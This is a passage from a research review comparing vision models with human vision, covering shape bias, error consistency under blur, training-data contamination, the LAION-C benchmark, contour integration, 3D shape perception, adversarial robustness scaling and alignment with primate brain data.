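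Imagen's shape bias was 99%, at the top of the 92 to 99% range for individual people. Two other image generators, Stable Diffusion and Parti, scored 93% and 92%. Imagen's error consistency with people was 0.31, a new record. Jaini and colleagues also found that the generative models could interpret certain visual illusions. They suggested that the generative objective or the noise used in training might be responsible. The result also interested vision scientists, who have long disagreed about whether the brain recognizes objects by working up from the image or by testing the image against an internal model of what might be there.

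Generative training might be expected to help because it makes a model account for the whole image. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) points out that a discriminative classifier can satisfy its training objective with a few convenient features, such as a cat's fur. A generative model must learn the cat's outline as well, and should then give more weight to whichever features go with the label most consistently. This explains why a generative model would learn shape. It doesn't obviously explain a shape bias of 99%, because in ordinary photographs fur goes with cats about as consistently as cat shape does, and the model has to account for the fur too.

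*Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier* (2025) notes that most work on generative classifiers had used diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise, and that other kinds might not share their human-like properties.

### Blurring the test images

Wolff and colleagues proposed a much simpler explanation for Imagen's results. Imagen shrinks the benchmark's images from 224 by 224 pixels to 64 by 64 before processing them. This removes fine detail, so Imagen was in effect classifying blurrier images than the models it beat.

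To test this, they blurred the test images before giving them to OpenCLIP ViT-H-14, a discriminative CLIP-type model trained on about 2 billion captioned images. They didn't retrain or otherwise change the model. In a second test, they shrank the images to Imagen's resolution and enlarged them again.

| | OOD accuracy | Shape bias | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 72% | 96% | 0.43 |
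| ViT-22B, 384-pixel version | 80% | 87% | 0.26 |
| Imagen | 71% | 99% | 0.31 |
| OpenCLIP, sharp images | 78% | 60% | 0.28 |
| OpenCLIP, images shrunk to 64 × 64 | 75% | 91% | 0.35 |
| OpenCLIP, blurred images | 72% | 96% | 0.37 |

Blurring images raised OpenCLIP's error consistency from 0.28 to 0.37, halving the gap that had remained between Imagen and people. Its shape bias rose from 60% to the human average. Blur had similar effects on almost all the other models tested, but too much blur made the errors less human-like again.

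I think this badly weakens the case for generative training, although it doesn't quite finish it off.

At Imagen's resolution, a discriminative model made errors more like people's than Imagen did (0.35 against 0.31), so a generative objective isn't necessary to explain Imagen's score. But shrinking the images raised OpenCLIP's shape bias only to 91%, compared with Imagen's 99%. Wolff and colleagues didn't test Imagen on higher-resolution images, and their explanation covers Imagen but not Stable Diffusion or Parti.

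They argue that blur works because people don't see images at full sharpness either. The optics of the eye, the spacing of light receptors in the retina and the first stages of processing in the brain all lose fine detail. Vision scientists describe the combined effect with the contrast sensitivity function, which gives the faintest pattern of stripes a person can see at a given stripe width and viewing time. For an image shown for 200 milliseconds, the function looks much like a blur filter.

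Wolff and colleagues chose the blur strength that scored best on the benchmark, so they may have fitted it to the test, but measurements of human vision support a similar choice. The blur that best matches the contrast sensitivity function has almost the same width, about 2.5 pixels. When they filtered the images with the function itself, using measurements from 1979, OpenCLIP scored 0.365, statistically indistinguishable from its score with the best blur. They also ran a computer search for the filter that gives the most human-like errors. It found another kind of blur, which scored 0.38, but the search used the test images and the human answers to them.

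The people had seen the images less clearly than the models had, which explained part of the apparent difference in how people and models recognize objects.

### Accuracy against shared errors

Blurring also lowered OpenCLIP's accuracy from 78% to 72%, exactly the human average, and one might wonder whether the more human-like errors came simply from making more of them. A rearranged formula for kappa helps to answer this. If two deciders have accuracies *p* and *q* and are both right on a share *r* of the images, then

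$$\kappa = \frac{2(r - pq)}{p + q - 2pq}$$

When the blur lowered OpenCLIP's accuracy by six percentage points, its kappa rose from 0.28 to 0.37. If the added errors had fallen on random images, kappa would have dropped to about 0.24, based on the average accuracies. The blur must therefore have made the model fail mainly on images that people also miss.

Wolff and colleagues used the same formula to find the best score any model could get. Fixing the number of correct answers also fixes the formula's denominator, and the ideal model is then right on the images that most people get right and wrong on the rest. Trying every possible number of correct answers gives a maximum error consistency of 0.674, at an accuracy of 67%. Above that accuracy, the highest possible agreement with people falls as accuracy rises.

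The maximum is well above the agreement of 0.43 between one person and another. It can be higher because each person makes some errors that nobody else makes, so a model that missed only the images most people miss would agree with each person better than people agree with each other. A model that reached 0.43 would predict one person's errors as well as another person does, but it could still improve.

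Wolff and colleagues think the trade-off has a cause beyond the arithmetic. They argue that a model can only be more accurate than people by using features that people don't use, which should generally make its behaviour less like theirs. If they are right, scale that keeps raising accuracy will eventually make models less human-like on this benchmark, whatever its effect at lower accuracy.

### Changing a model's shape bias with a prompt

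A vision-language model's shape bias depends partly on the question it is asked. These models join a language model to an image-processing network so that a user can ask about a picture in words. Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2025) tested them in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* With a neutral question, most of the models chose the shape in 53 to 74% of their shape-or-texture decisions, far above the 22% of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 but far below the rate for people.

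They then asked some of the models to identify either the shape or the texture, and had another language model search for more effective wordings. Changing only the prompt moved the shape bias of InternVL-Chat 1.1 between 49% and 72%, with little effect on its accuracy. Prompts that favoured texture generally worked better than prompts that favoured shape. The search used the same images as the test, so the range may not carry over to other images.

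Instructions also change people's shape bias. In an earlier experiment, it fell from 96% to about 70% when people were told to ignore the shape and name the texture. The model's highest shape bias was therefore roughly the same as that of people trying not to use shape. A single shape-bias figure doesn't show how far a person or model can move from its default, and people and the model seem more alike in how far they can move than in their defaults.

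Several of the study's models combine the same image-processing network with language models of different sizes, so the results also bear on the effect of size. In one family, LLaVA-NeXT, shape bias was 0.2, 2.7 and 3.9 percentage points below that of the image network alone with language models of 7, 13 and 34 billion parameters. In an older family, LLaVA v1.5, it was 1.5 points above with 7 billion parameters and 4.2 above with 13 billion. The paper's 2024 preprint concludes that the size of the language model doesn't seem to correlate with shape bias. It also finds no guarantee that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, brings shape bias closer to that of humans, though only three of the models were candidates for that comparison.

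### Errors on harder images

Averaging over all the distortions can hide how a model behaves as images get harder, so in March 2026 Xu, Dickens and colleagues reanalysed the benchmark by how hard the images were for people, in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*. For each distortion at each strength, they measured how far human accuracy fell below its level on undistorted images, relative to the normal variation on those images. This puts a heavy blur and a strong rotation on the same scale. The conditions fell into four groups, from nearly normal images to ones on which people were only guessing, and they compared models on the middle two.

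Another measure is how often two decision makers, human or model, give the same wrong answer when both miss an image. Kappa doesn't measure this, so one can be high while the other is low. With low-contrast images, for example, people mostly missed the same images but rarely gave the same wrong answer.

Which models made the most human-like errors depended on how hard the images were. On moderately hard images, convolutional networks had more human-like errors than vision transformers. On very hard images the order reversed, and under heavy blur or noise the convolutional networks' error consistency with people fell almost to zero. Vision-language models such as CLIP did well at both levels. On moderately hard images, several models gave the same wrong answer as a person almost as often as another person did, but overall no model agreed with people nearly as much as people agreed with each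 other.

Vision transformers may have agreed poorly with people on moderately hard images partly because they made fewer mistakes. Xu and colleagues divided each model's agreement with people by the agreement among people, which doesn't correct for the lower maximum agreement that a more accurate model can reach. The convolutional networks' sharp drop in agreement is harder to explain away, and it shows that human-like errors on mildly distorted images don't reliably predict human-like errors on more distorted ones.

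The success of the vision-language models fits the idea that human captions help. Xu and colleagues suggest that knowledge from language may steer these models towards the confusions people make, but say they can't tell how much of the difference between families comes from architecture and how much from training. The vision-language models had also usually seen many more images.

### Why finished models cannot isolate scale

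Comparing finished models is a good way to refute general claims, because one counterexample is enough. Noisy Student shows that high accuracy on distorted images doesn't guarantee human-like errors, and the blurred OpenCLIP shows that a human-level shape bias doesn't require generative training. It is much harder to work out what caused a difference between two models' results. ViT-22B and CLIP, for example, differ in size, number of images, kind of label, training objective and image resolution.

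Geirhos and colleagues tried to separate some of these influences statistically. Across their 52 models, errors were significantly more human-like for models trained on large datasets and for transformers. But they counted every dataset bigger than ImageNet as "large", which grouped datasets of 14 million and 940 million images together, and CLIP's captions with Noisy Student's machine-made labels. Even with the other factors included, the analysis explained only about half of the variation in error consistency.

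Their results do contain a few pairs of models with the same architecture and different amounts of data:

| Architecture | Training images | OOD accuracy | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1.3 million → 940 million | 56% → 68% | 0.208 → 0.211 |
| ViT-B | 1.3 million → 14 million | 66% → 67% | 0.223 → 0.209 |
| ViT-L | 1.3 million → 14 million | 71% → 73% | 0.222 → 0.206 |

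In all three pairs, the model trained on more data was more accurate, but its errors were about as human-like or slightly less so. These scores are averages over all 17 datasets, so losses on some datasets may hide gains on the five where people did better than the models. In other pairs, the model trained on more data made more human-like errors. A ResNeXt-101 trained on 940 million images scored 0.237, against 0.182 for one trained on ImageNet, but it was also a wider network. Training methods also differed within the pairs, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of data.

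The closest thing to a controlled comparison of model size is a family of six networks called BiT-M, all trained on the same 14 million images. Their accuracy rose from 65% for the smallest to 69% for the largest. Their error consistency with people ranged from 0.204 to 0.252 with no clear trend by size. It was 0.240 for the smallest and 0.233 for the largest.

The pattern looks similar for CLIP models since 2021. OpenCLIP ViT-H-14 is much larger than the original CLIP and was trained on about five times as many images. Its accuracy on the benchmark is 78%, compared with 71% for the original, but its error consistency on sharp images is still 0.28. Blurring the images, with the model's parameters unchanged, changed that figure by 0.09, more than the gap between most of the models on the benchmark.

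## Images unlike anything in web-scale training data

OpenCLIP's 78% accuracy on distorted images may partly reflect training on similar images, since the web is full of sketches, silhouettes and blurred snapshots. This problem is called test-set contamination. The term narrowly means that the training data contain copies of the test images, but it can also mean that they contain other images of the same kind, so the test is no longer out-of-distribution.

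### What CLIP learns from drawings

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, searched LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned web images, for near-duplicates of test images. One of the test sets was ImageNet-Sketch, which contains black-and-white sketches of ImageNet's categories. LAION-400M contained near-duplicates of 3.1% of the sketches, compared with 0.04% for ImageNet's training photographs. A CLIP model trained on LAION-400M correctly classified up to 69% of the duplicated sketches, but only 35% of the sketches least like its training data.

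The researchers also retrained CLIP without the similar images, because duplicated sketches may simply be easier. For each test sketch, they found the most similar image in ImageNet and removed every LAION image more similar than that. This left the web data no closer to the test sketches than ImageNet is. The filtering removed 8.3 million of about 200 million images, and accuracy on the sketches fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. An ImageNet-trained model that does equally well on ordinary photographs would be expected to get about 14%. The researchers concluded that close matches explain only a small part of CLIP's advantage.

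But this procedure removed only the images closest to the test sketches. If the test included a sketch of a dog, it removed similar sketches of dogs but left most sketches of other animals. CLIP might have learned what sketches look like from sketches of cats and what dogs look like from photographs, then combined the two.

A year later, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues tried to remove the whole style from the training data (*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, 2024). They sorted 19,000 LAION images by hand into photographs, renditions (such as drawings and paintings, with flat or simplified textures) and ambiguous cases, then trained classifiers to sort the rest, with strict thresholds so that few images would be misclassified. At least 6.4% of the images in the earlier study's most thoroughly pruned dataset were renditions.

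Researchers trained CLIP from scratch on 57 million photographs and compared it with models trained on equally large mixtures of photographs and other kinds of images. They also removed images that didn't belong in the test sets, such as photographs in a test of drawings.

| Training data (57 million images) | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
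| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| Photographs, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |

CLIP lost more than half its accuracy on renditions when it was trained without them. The random sample also contained many ambiguous images, but the last row shows that clear renditions are enough to restore the accuracy.

Training on more photographs didn't close the gap. With anywhere from 4 million to 57 million training images, the photograph-only model had about 0.4 times the mixed model's accuracy on most of the rendition tests. Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect the same at larger scales, although they tested one fairly small architecture and far fewer images than the billions now in use. More photographs did help somewhat, because a model trained on more of them needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy.

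The experiments in the 2023 and 2024 papers are compatible, although the 2024 paper presents its results as a direct challenge to the earlier one. CLIP seems to need some drawings in its training data, but they don't have to closely resemble the test images. This fits the Bayesian argument that a new kind of data can settle questions that more photographs would leave open.

People have also seen drawings since childhood, so a sketch test doesn't show how they handle an unfamiliar kind of image either. A fairer comparison needs images that are new to both people and models.

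### Six new distortions

Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, designed a benchmark for this purpose. It is meant to replace ImageNet-C, an older test made of blur, noise, weather effects and digital artefacts, all of which are common in web images. LAION-C has six artificial distortions:

- Mosaic rebuilds the picture from small tiles, each a different photograph of roughly the right colour.
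- Glitched shifts horizontal pieces of the picture sideways and moves its colour channels out of line.
- Vertical Lines redraws it with short, bent vertical strokes.
- Geometric Shapes covers it with overlapping circles, squares and stars.
- Stickers covers it with small patches of other photographs.
- Luminance Checkerboard brightens and darkens alternate squares of a grid.

Each distortion comes in five strengths. The benchmark uses 273 photographs from each of 16 categories, which gives more than 130,000 distorted images. Li and colleagues tested 58 vision models, along with the general-purpose models GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They also tested 19 people in a laboratory, in 11,400 trials overall.

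One check on whether LAION-C's distortions are unfamiliar is its Fréchet inception distance (FID) from LAION, which measures how much the statistics of two image collections differ after a neural network has turned the images into numbers. The distance was about 70 for LAION-C and about 40 for the older ImageNet-C. Models also performed much worse on LAION-C. Both results suggest that LAION-C is further from ordinary web images than ImageNet-C is, though LAION may still contain some photo mosaics or glitch art, which people make and post online.

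A test can also be hard because the distortion has destroyed the information needed to answer. To rule this out, the researchers fine-tuned a large vision transformer on more than 336,000 images with the same distortions. Its accuracy rose from 51% to 94% on Vertical Lines and from 45% to 81% on Mosaic, so most of the distorted images can still be classified. The gains also show how misleading a robustness test can be if a model has trained on its distortions.

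The scores below are averages over the five strengths. The "best model" column covers the 18 models for which the paper lists full results.

| Distortion | Average person | Best person | Best model | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 50.8% | 58.0% | 53.6% | 42.8% |
| Glitched | 71.0% | 78.7% | 78.2% | 65.1% |
| Vertical Lines | 43.6% | 55.3% | 58.2% | 45.4% |
| Geometric Shapes | 34.3% | 40.4% | 81.0% | 54.2% |
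| Stickers | 29.1% | 35.7% | 53.4% | 36.5% |
| Luminance Checkerboard | 53.1% | 63.4% | 98.6% | 80.1% |

The best models beat the best person by a wide margin on the last three distortions. On the first three, the best models and the best people were close, though people did better than every model on the strongest version of Vertical Lines. The most accurate model overall, from the EVA family, got 67.5% right, while GPT-4o got 54.1% and the average person got 47.0%. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro are from 2024, so these figures are weak evidence of how people compare with the general-purpose models of 2026.

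These results suggest that web-scale training improves generalization, in addition to making more kinds of images familiar. An ordinary ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet scored 20%, while several large models trained on web data scored more than 50%. Dataset size alone doesn't explain the difference. A mid-sized vision transformer trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet, scored 47%. A similar-sized one trained on LAION's captioned images scored only 36%, although it also divided images into coarser patches.

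Some of the distortions may be less novel than they look. EVA models train by filling in hidden parts of images, and Li and colleagues suggest this may help them when shapes or stickers hide an object. If so, the training method prepared them for missing parts, even if the training images contained nothing like LAION-C. This can't be the full explanation, because BEiT-v2 also trains on partly hidden images but scored only about 12% on Geometric Shapes, where guessing would give about 6%.

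### Whether higher accuracy now means less human-like vision

Li and colleagues conclude that better performance on such tests now indicates superhuman, and therefore less human-like, vision. They base this partly on error consistency (kappa) between models and people, which ranged from about 0 to 0.4. Older models had a similar range on the 2021 benchmark, so Li and colleagues infer that models have become more accurate without becoming more human-like.

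Kappa is weak evidence for this when the accuracies differ so much. The highest possible kappa is about 0.60 when the EVA model scores 67.5% and the average person scores 47.0%, and the limit is far lower for some distortions. On Luminance Checkerboard, the EVA model got 97.2% right and people got 53.1%, so kappa can't exceed about 0.06. A model that recognized objects exactly as people do but handled uneven lighting better would score close to zero there. On Mosaic, the EVA model and the average person were within two percentage points of each other and the limit is about 0.96, so a low kappa on Mosaic alone would be much more informative than a low kappa over all six distortions.

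Combining images of different difficulty can also make kappa too high. Suppose a person and a model each get 90% of mildly distorted images right and 10% of severely distorted ones, and their mistakes within each group are unrelated. They will agree on 82% of the images. If the two groups are equally large, both are 50% accurate overall, so kappa is 0.64, even though the only similarity is that both find severe distortion harder. Li and colleagues compared each model with a single list of human responses covering all distortion strengths, so part of their kappa may come from this effect.

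The data also can't be used to measure how consistent people are with each other, because each participant saw different images, leaving only one human answer per image. On the 2021 benchmark, kappa between people was 0.43. If people agreed equally well on LAION-C, a model with a kappa of 0.4 would be nearly as consistent with a person as another person is, but it would be far less consistent than that if people agreed much better.

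Viewing time also complicates the comparison with older results. People saw each LAION-C image for 2.5 seconds, rather than the 200 milliseconds used in the older experiments, and then had 2 seconds to choose a category. The extra time makes the models' higher accuracy more convincing, because people weren't rushed. But it also lets people look around the image and reconsider, which may change the errors they make. Because the images and viewing times differ, a similar kappa can't show that models have made no progress towards human-like vision.

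The Stickers images provide better evidence that models and people use different strategies. At the highest strength, the patches cover about 92% of the object, but some models still classify the image correctly. Li and colleagues think these models use what remains of the background, such as water that suggests a boat. People would use this shortcut less, but Li and colleagues didn't test which parts of the images the models relied on. So a difference in strategy is plausible for heavily covered objects, but the kappa scores don't establish it for LAION-C as a whole.

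### Recognizing an object from fragments of its outline

On tasks where people still outperform models, higher accuracy can make a model more human-like. One example is contour integration, the ability to join separate pieces of an outline into a single shape. It lets a person recognize a drawing of a pan with most of its lines erased.

*Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (Lonnqvist, Scialom et al., 2025) tested 50 people and 1,038 models on fragmented drawings of everyday objects. People saw each drawing for 200 milliseconds, then a patch of visual noise, and chose which of 12 categories the object belonged to. The number of fragments varied from 12% to 100% of the maximum that would fit along the outline. Half the participants saw short lines that followed the outline, and the other half saw dots.

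With only 35% of the fragments, people got about half the objects right. Most models that answered without extra training barely beat chance, which was about 8%. Lonnqvist and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on each model's internal activity, using 120 new fragmented images. This improved the models' scores a lot, and on the sparsest drawings they did about as well as people. But for the same proportional increase in fragments, people's accuracy rose about three times as much as these models' did.

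Accuracy correlated more strongly with the size of a model's training set (0.81) than with the amount of computation it uses per image (0.33). Only models trained on around 5 billion images began to approach human accuracy. Without any extra training, GPT-4o was almost as accurate as people.

People recognized objects more easily from lines than from dots, presumably because a line shows which way the outline runs. On average, models did too, and the difference was larger in models with larger training sets (a correlation of 0.59). Some neuroscientists attribute contour integration to connections between neighbouring cells in an early visual area of the brain. Standard networks lack those connections, so the result suggests that a system can also learn contour integration from data.

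This is good but limited evidence that a human-like preference can appear as training data grow. Lonnqvist and colleagues trained 514 of the models themselves, mostly on smaller datasets. Only models that were already trained used the largest datasets, and those models also differ in ways other than dataset size. The study compared accuracy but not errors on the same drawings, so GPT-4o may have made errors on different drawings than people did. The researchers had not published the drawings when they tested the models, so direct contamination is unlikely, but web images include many dotted and broken outlines.

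Targeted training produced a similar preference without billions of images. Small networks trained on ImageNet together with fragmented versions of its pictures got better at fragmented objects, but slightly worse at ordinary colour images. They also acquired a stronger shape bias than a network that other researchers had trained specifically to favour shape. Using the right kind of data can therefore partly substitute for using more of it, at least for a single ability.

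### 3D shape from several views

The kind of data seems to matter even more for 3D shape. In *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning*, Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa (2026) used a test with three pictures, two of the same object from different angles and one of a different object. The task is to pick the odd one out. Some objects are familiar, such as chairs, and others are computer-generated abstract shapes. More than 300 people completed about 25,000 trials.

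The most successful model, VGGT, had trained on sets of images of the same scene taken from different positions. It learned to predict where the camera had been and how far away each part of the scene was, without using captions or object names. It also outputs confidence scores for its predictions. Bonnen and colleagues gave it the test pictures in pairs and took the object with the lowest confidence scores as the odd one out, since two different objects don't fit together as views of one scene. They didn't train it on the test.

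On a scale where 0% is chance and 100% is perfect, VGGT scored 83.0% and people scored 78.9%, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. DINOv2, a strong model that trains on single images, scored 28.5%. VGGT uses DINOv2 as its first stage, so most of the improvement came from its additional stages and multi-view training. Even the best of the larger models trained on single images had only about half the accuracy of people. But three other multi-view models also fell short, so having several views isn't sufficient.

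VGGT also predicted which trials people would find difficult. Bonnen and colleagues sorted the trials into 30 groups by the model's confidence. People got 63.0% right in the group where the model was least confident and 92.5% where it was most confident, and the correlation across groups was 0.83. This doesn't show that people and VGGT picked the same wrong object, so saying that VGGT predicts human errors could overstate the result.

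To study reaction times, Bonnen and colleagues found the earliest of VGGT's 24 layers at which the right answer appeared and then stayed the same. People took longer on trials that VGGT solved in later layers, with averages ranging from about 3.2 to 4.2 seconds. The correlation was 0.80 across groups of trials. After controlling for the model's confidence, it was only 0.16, but still statistically significant. Averaging over groups removes much of the variation between individual trials, so the 0.80 doesn't show how accurately the model predicts a single response. Bonnen and colleagues also caution that the match may come from the difficulty of the task rather than from a shared method. For instance, people move their eyes back and forth between the pictures, while VGGT processes them in a single pass.

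Captions and other human descriptions are therefore not necessary for human-level performance on this test. The training data still resemble human experience in some ways, because people also see scenes from several positions as they move, and have information about depth and their own movement.

### Small changes that fool classifiers

Small image changes designed to fool a classifier still mislead networks much more than people. Adversarial training reduces the problem. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) investigated whether scale could solve it. They used CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten categories. Good models classify nearly all of the ordinary pictures correctly, but the best earlier model got only 71% right when each pixel value could change by up to 8 on a scale of 255.

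They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million artificial pictures. They then fitted equations that predict a network's loss, a measure of its error, from its size and training data. For perfectly realistic training pictures, one of these equations is

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

Here *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training pictures. The first two terms shrink as the network and dataset grow, while *E* stays constant. *B* and *E* are larger for less realistic pictures, so adding poor-quality data helps less.

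They used the equations to train a better model, which got 73.7% of the altered pictures right. They also found that the previous best model was too large for its training data. A network with less than a third as many parameters, trained on more pictures with the same amount of computation, did slightly better. But the equations predict that accuracy will level off near 90%, and that even reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest AI chips available at the time. Those predictions extrapolate far beyond the experiments and cover one dataset and one type of network, so better training methods could make them obsolete.

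To find out why accuracy might level off, three members of the research team classified the 2,629 altered pictures that the best model had misclassified. They got about 64% right on average. If they had also classified all the other altered pictures in the test correctly, their overall accuracy would have been 90.5%, close to the predicted limit.

Some of the changes affected what people saw. Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of the 2,629 pictures to be invalid, because the original object was no longer recognizable or the picture now seemed to show something else. In 39% of these, the model and most of the people gave the same wrong answer, so it is hard to count these as failures of the model.

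Earlier experiments also found that image changes designed to fool networks can mislead people. Bartoldson and colleagues cite several, including a 2023 study by Veerabadran and colleagues. In a 2018 study by Elsayed and colleagues, people were fooled only when they had limited time. Gaziv and colleagues found in 2023 that these changes fool people more easily if the target network has had adversarial training. This suggests that adversarial training makes networks sensitive to more of the features people use, which is consistent with adversarially trained networks making more human-like errors on the 2021 benchmark.

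Excluding the invalid pictures raises the model's accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5% and the estimate for people from 90.5% to 96.5%, so the gap stays at about 17 percentage points. The estimate for people is generous because it assumes they would make no mistakes on the pictures the model got right. The pictures were also designed to fool the model, not the three people, so the comparison doesn't show how people would do against changes designed for them. Still, the best model failed on 1,902 of the 10,000 test pictures after changes that left the object recognizable to people.

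## Scaling experiments and the features models use to recognize objects

In *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, Gokce and Schrimpf (2025) trained more than 600 networks from scratch to isolate the effect of scale. They used several architectures, including convolutional networks and vision transformers, and varied the number of parameters. The training data ranged from one image per category to all of ImageNet or EcoSet, a set of about 1.5 million photographs whose categories are meant to reflect the objects people encounter.

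They measured behavioural and neural alignment. For behavioural alignment, they trained a simple classifier on each network's activity for 2,160 labelled images, then compared its pattern of confusions on 240 other images with data from a 2018 study of people and monkeys. For neural alignment, they tested how well a weighted sum of the network's activity predicted recordings from four areas of the monkey visual system. They divided each score by the highest possible score, so 1 is a perfect match.

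### How fast the scores rise

If *C* is the training computation divided by 10¹³ operations, the fitted curves are

$$S_{\text{behaviour}} = 1 - 1.4\,C^{-0.06} \qquad S_{\text{brain}} = 0.48 - 0.55\,C^{-0.16}$$

The behavioural score approaches 1 very slowly as computation (*C*) increases. The remaining gap is 1.4 *C*^−0.06, so ten times more computation closes only 13% of the gap, and halving it takes 2^(1/0.06), or about 100,000, times more. Because any exponent between 0.055 and 0.065 would round to 0.06, halving the gap could take from about 40,000 to 300,000 times more computation.

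The neural score approaches its limit much faster, but the limit is only 0.48. The distance to that limit halves each time computation grows about 76-fold.

| Training computation (operations) | Behavioural alignment | Neural alignment |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| 10²³ | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| 10²⁸ | 0.82 | 0.48 |

The last two rows extrapolate beyond the networks in the study. Gokce and Schrimpf warn that their curves may not hold outside the range they tested, and the behavioural limit of 1 is especially uncertain. The curve 0.8 − 1.28 *C*^−0.082 never rises above 0.8, yet it stays within 0.01 of the published curve from 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ operations. It would therefore be hard to tell from measurements in that range whether a network will eventually match people or stop well short.

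The behavioural test is also narrow. It has only 240 images, and the classifier is first trained on labelled examples, so the test provides little evidence about unfamiliar kinds of input. Behavioural alignment closely followed the networks' accuracy on ordinary photographs. A network that can barely recognize anything won't share people's confusions, so some of the rise in alignment may come from better recognition.

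All the networks behind these two curves learned to classify images. When Gokce and Schrimpf trained other networks without labels, behavioural alignment again kept rising while neural alignment levelled off. Neural alignment also levelled off in 94 ready-made models, including CLIP and DINOv2, whose more varied training data seemed to improve only their behavioural alignment.

### Why data helped more than parameters

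For neural alignment, adding data worked better than adding parameters. Gokce and Schrimpf estimated that scaling up parameters alone would raise the score to at most 0.44, compared with 0.46 for more ImageNet data and 0.48 for more EcoSet data. They also fitted an equation of the same form as the one for adversarial robustness, with separate terms for parameters and data. Once a network is large enough, most of the remaining possible improvement is in the data term, which adding parameters does not reduce. The best way to use ten times more computation is to train on about five times as many images and use twice as many parameters.

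This fits the Bayesian argument, since extra parameters add no new evidence. The evidence also has to be relevant. Training on photographs of places gave lower alignment than the curves for general image collections predicted, and training on handwritten digits barely helped.

More data also made the architectures' scores converge. Convolutional networks predicted neurons' responses fairly well even before training, because their design resembles some of what the visual system does. Vision transformers lack much of that built-in structure and needed far more images to catch up. With enough data, the networks' starting structure mattered less than what they learned, as with the two Bayesian learners.

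But the architectures' neural scores converged at less than half the maximum, so none came close to matching the brain. No architecture started with a similar advantage in behavioural score, because every untrained network scored close to zero.

### Models that predict neurons less well

Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, argue that the best models have become worse at predicting brain activity. They ordered models by ImageNet accuracy instead of computation. Up to about 70% accuracy, more accurate models also better predicted the responses of neurons in the inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of the monkey visual system. The best models at that point explained about half of the variation in those responses, and models with higher accuracy explained less.

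They found a similar reversal in recordings from monkeys looking at different parts of the same picture. EVA-02, a 2023 model that classified ImageNet photographs more accurately than people, predicted the neurons' responses no better than MobileNetV3, from 2019.

The trend lines in these comparisons follow the best-scoring models at each level of accuracy. Such a line always falls after its highest point, so the evidence is in how far it falls and how many models follow it. It's also unclear whether scale caused the fall. Among the less accurate models, those with larger training sets predicted neurons better. Among the more accurate ones, Linsley and colleagues found that neither the number of parameters, the variety of training data nor the architecture explained the differences.

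### The parts of a picture people find useful

The same researchers also compared the parts of an image that people and models use to recognize an object. Their human data came from ClickMe, an online game that Linsley, Shiebler and colleagues (2018) describe in *Learning what and where to attend*. A player sees a photograph labeled with the object's name and uses the mouse to paint the parts most useful for recognizing the object. The round ends when a neural network, given only the painted parts, names the object correctly, or after seven seconds. The player scores more points if the network succeeds sooner.

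The game's 1,235 players produced 472,946 maps of 196,499 ImageNet photographs. Combining several players' maps of a photograph shows how often people chose each part. They mostly chose the face for animals and often chose the front for vehicles and other objects.

Because their partner was a network, players might have learned what helped the network rather than what helps people. A separate experiment with 120 people eases this concern. Participants had about half a second to decide whether a partly hidden picture showed an animal. Their performance peaked when they could see 40% of the area marked in the ClickMe maps, which was 6% of the whole picture. When the visible parts came from maps of what catches people's attention when they have no task, participants needed to see the full picture to do as well.

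For models, researchers usually compute a gradient map, which shows how much the model's output would change if each pixel changed slightly. In *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022) compared such maps from 84 networks with the ClickMe maps. They scored each network's agreement with the ClickMe maps as a percentage of the agreement between two randomly chosen halves of the players. DenseNet-121 scored highest, at 38%. ConvNeXt was the most accurate network, classifying 85.8% of ImageNet photographs correctly, but it scored only 22%, the same as a network with 63% accuracy.

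Averaging all the players' maps produces a single map that mostly marks the middle of the picture. This map matched people better than half of the networks did.

Linsley and colleagues later found a similar peak in a larger set of models. An adversarially trained network agreed best with the ClickMe maps, and agreement dropped sharply among more accurate models. This peak occurred at a different model from the peaks for neurons.

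### What gradient maps can miss

A gradient map shows where in an image a model is sensitive to changes, but not which feature it uses there. If the map highlights a cat's face, the model may be using the shape of the face or the texture of its fur. Gradients also measure only the effect of small changes. If a cat's ears or whiskers alone are enough for the model to classify the image with certainty, slightly changing either may have almost no effect, even though the model would fail if both were removed.

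Training can also change a model's gradients more than its general strategy. Adversarial training directly reduces sensitivity to small pixel changes, which may partly explain why an adversarially trained network had the most human-like map.

Fel and colleagues also studied how people and models use the important regions with an experiment that didn't rely on gradients. They showed 199 people and the networks pictures with only some of the important parts visible, and measured how quickly accuracy at telling animals from other things rose as more parts appeared. Again, the network whose accuracy rose most like people's got only 63% of ImageNet right. The trade-off between accuracy and human-like strategy therefore doesn't depend entirely on gradient maps, although this test used only ten kinds of object and gave people about half a second to answer.

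### Whether the scaling results conflict

The behavioural results don't directly conflict, because they measure different behaviour. Gokce and Schrimpf's rising curve measures how closely models' confusions among objects match people's, while the falling curves of Fel, Linsley and their colleagues measure how closely the features models use to recognize objects match those people use. A model can confuse the same objects as people while using different parts of the picture, so both trends could continue.

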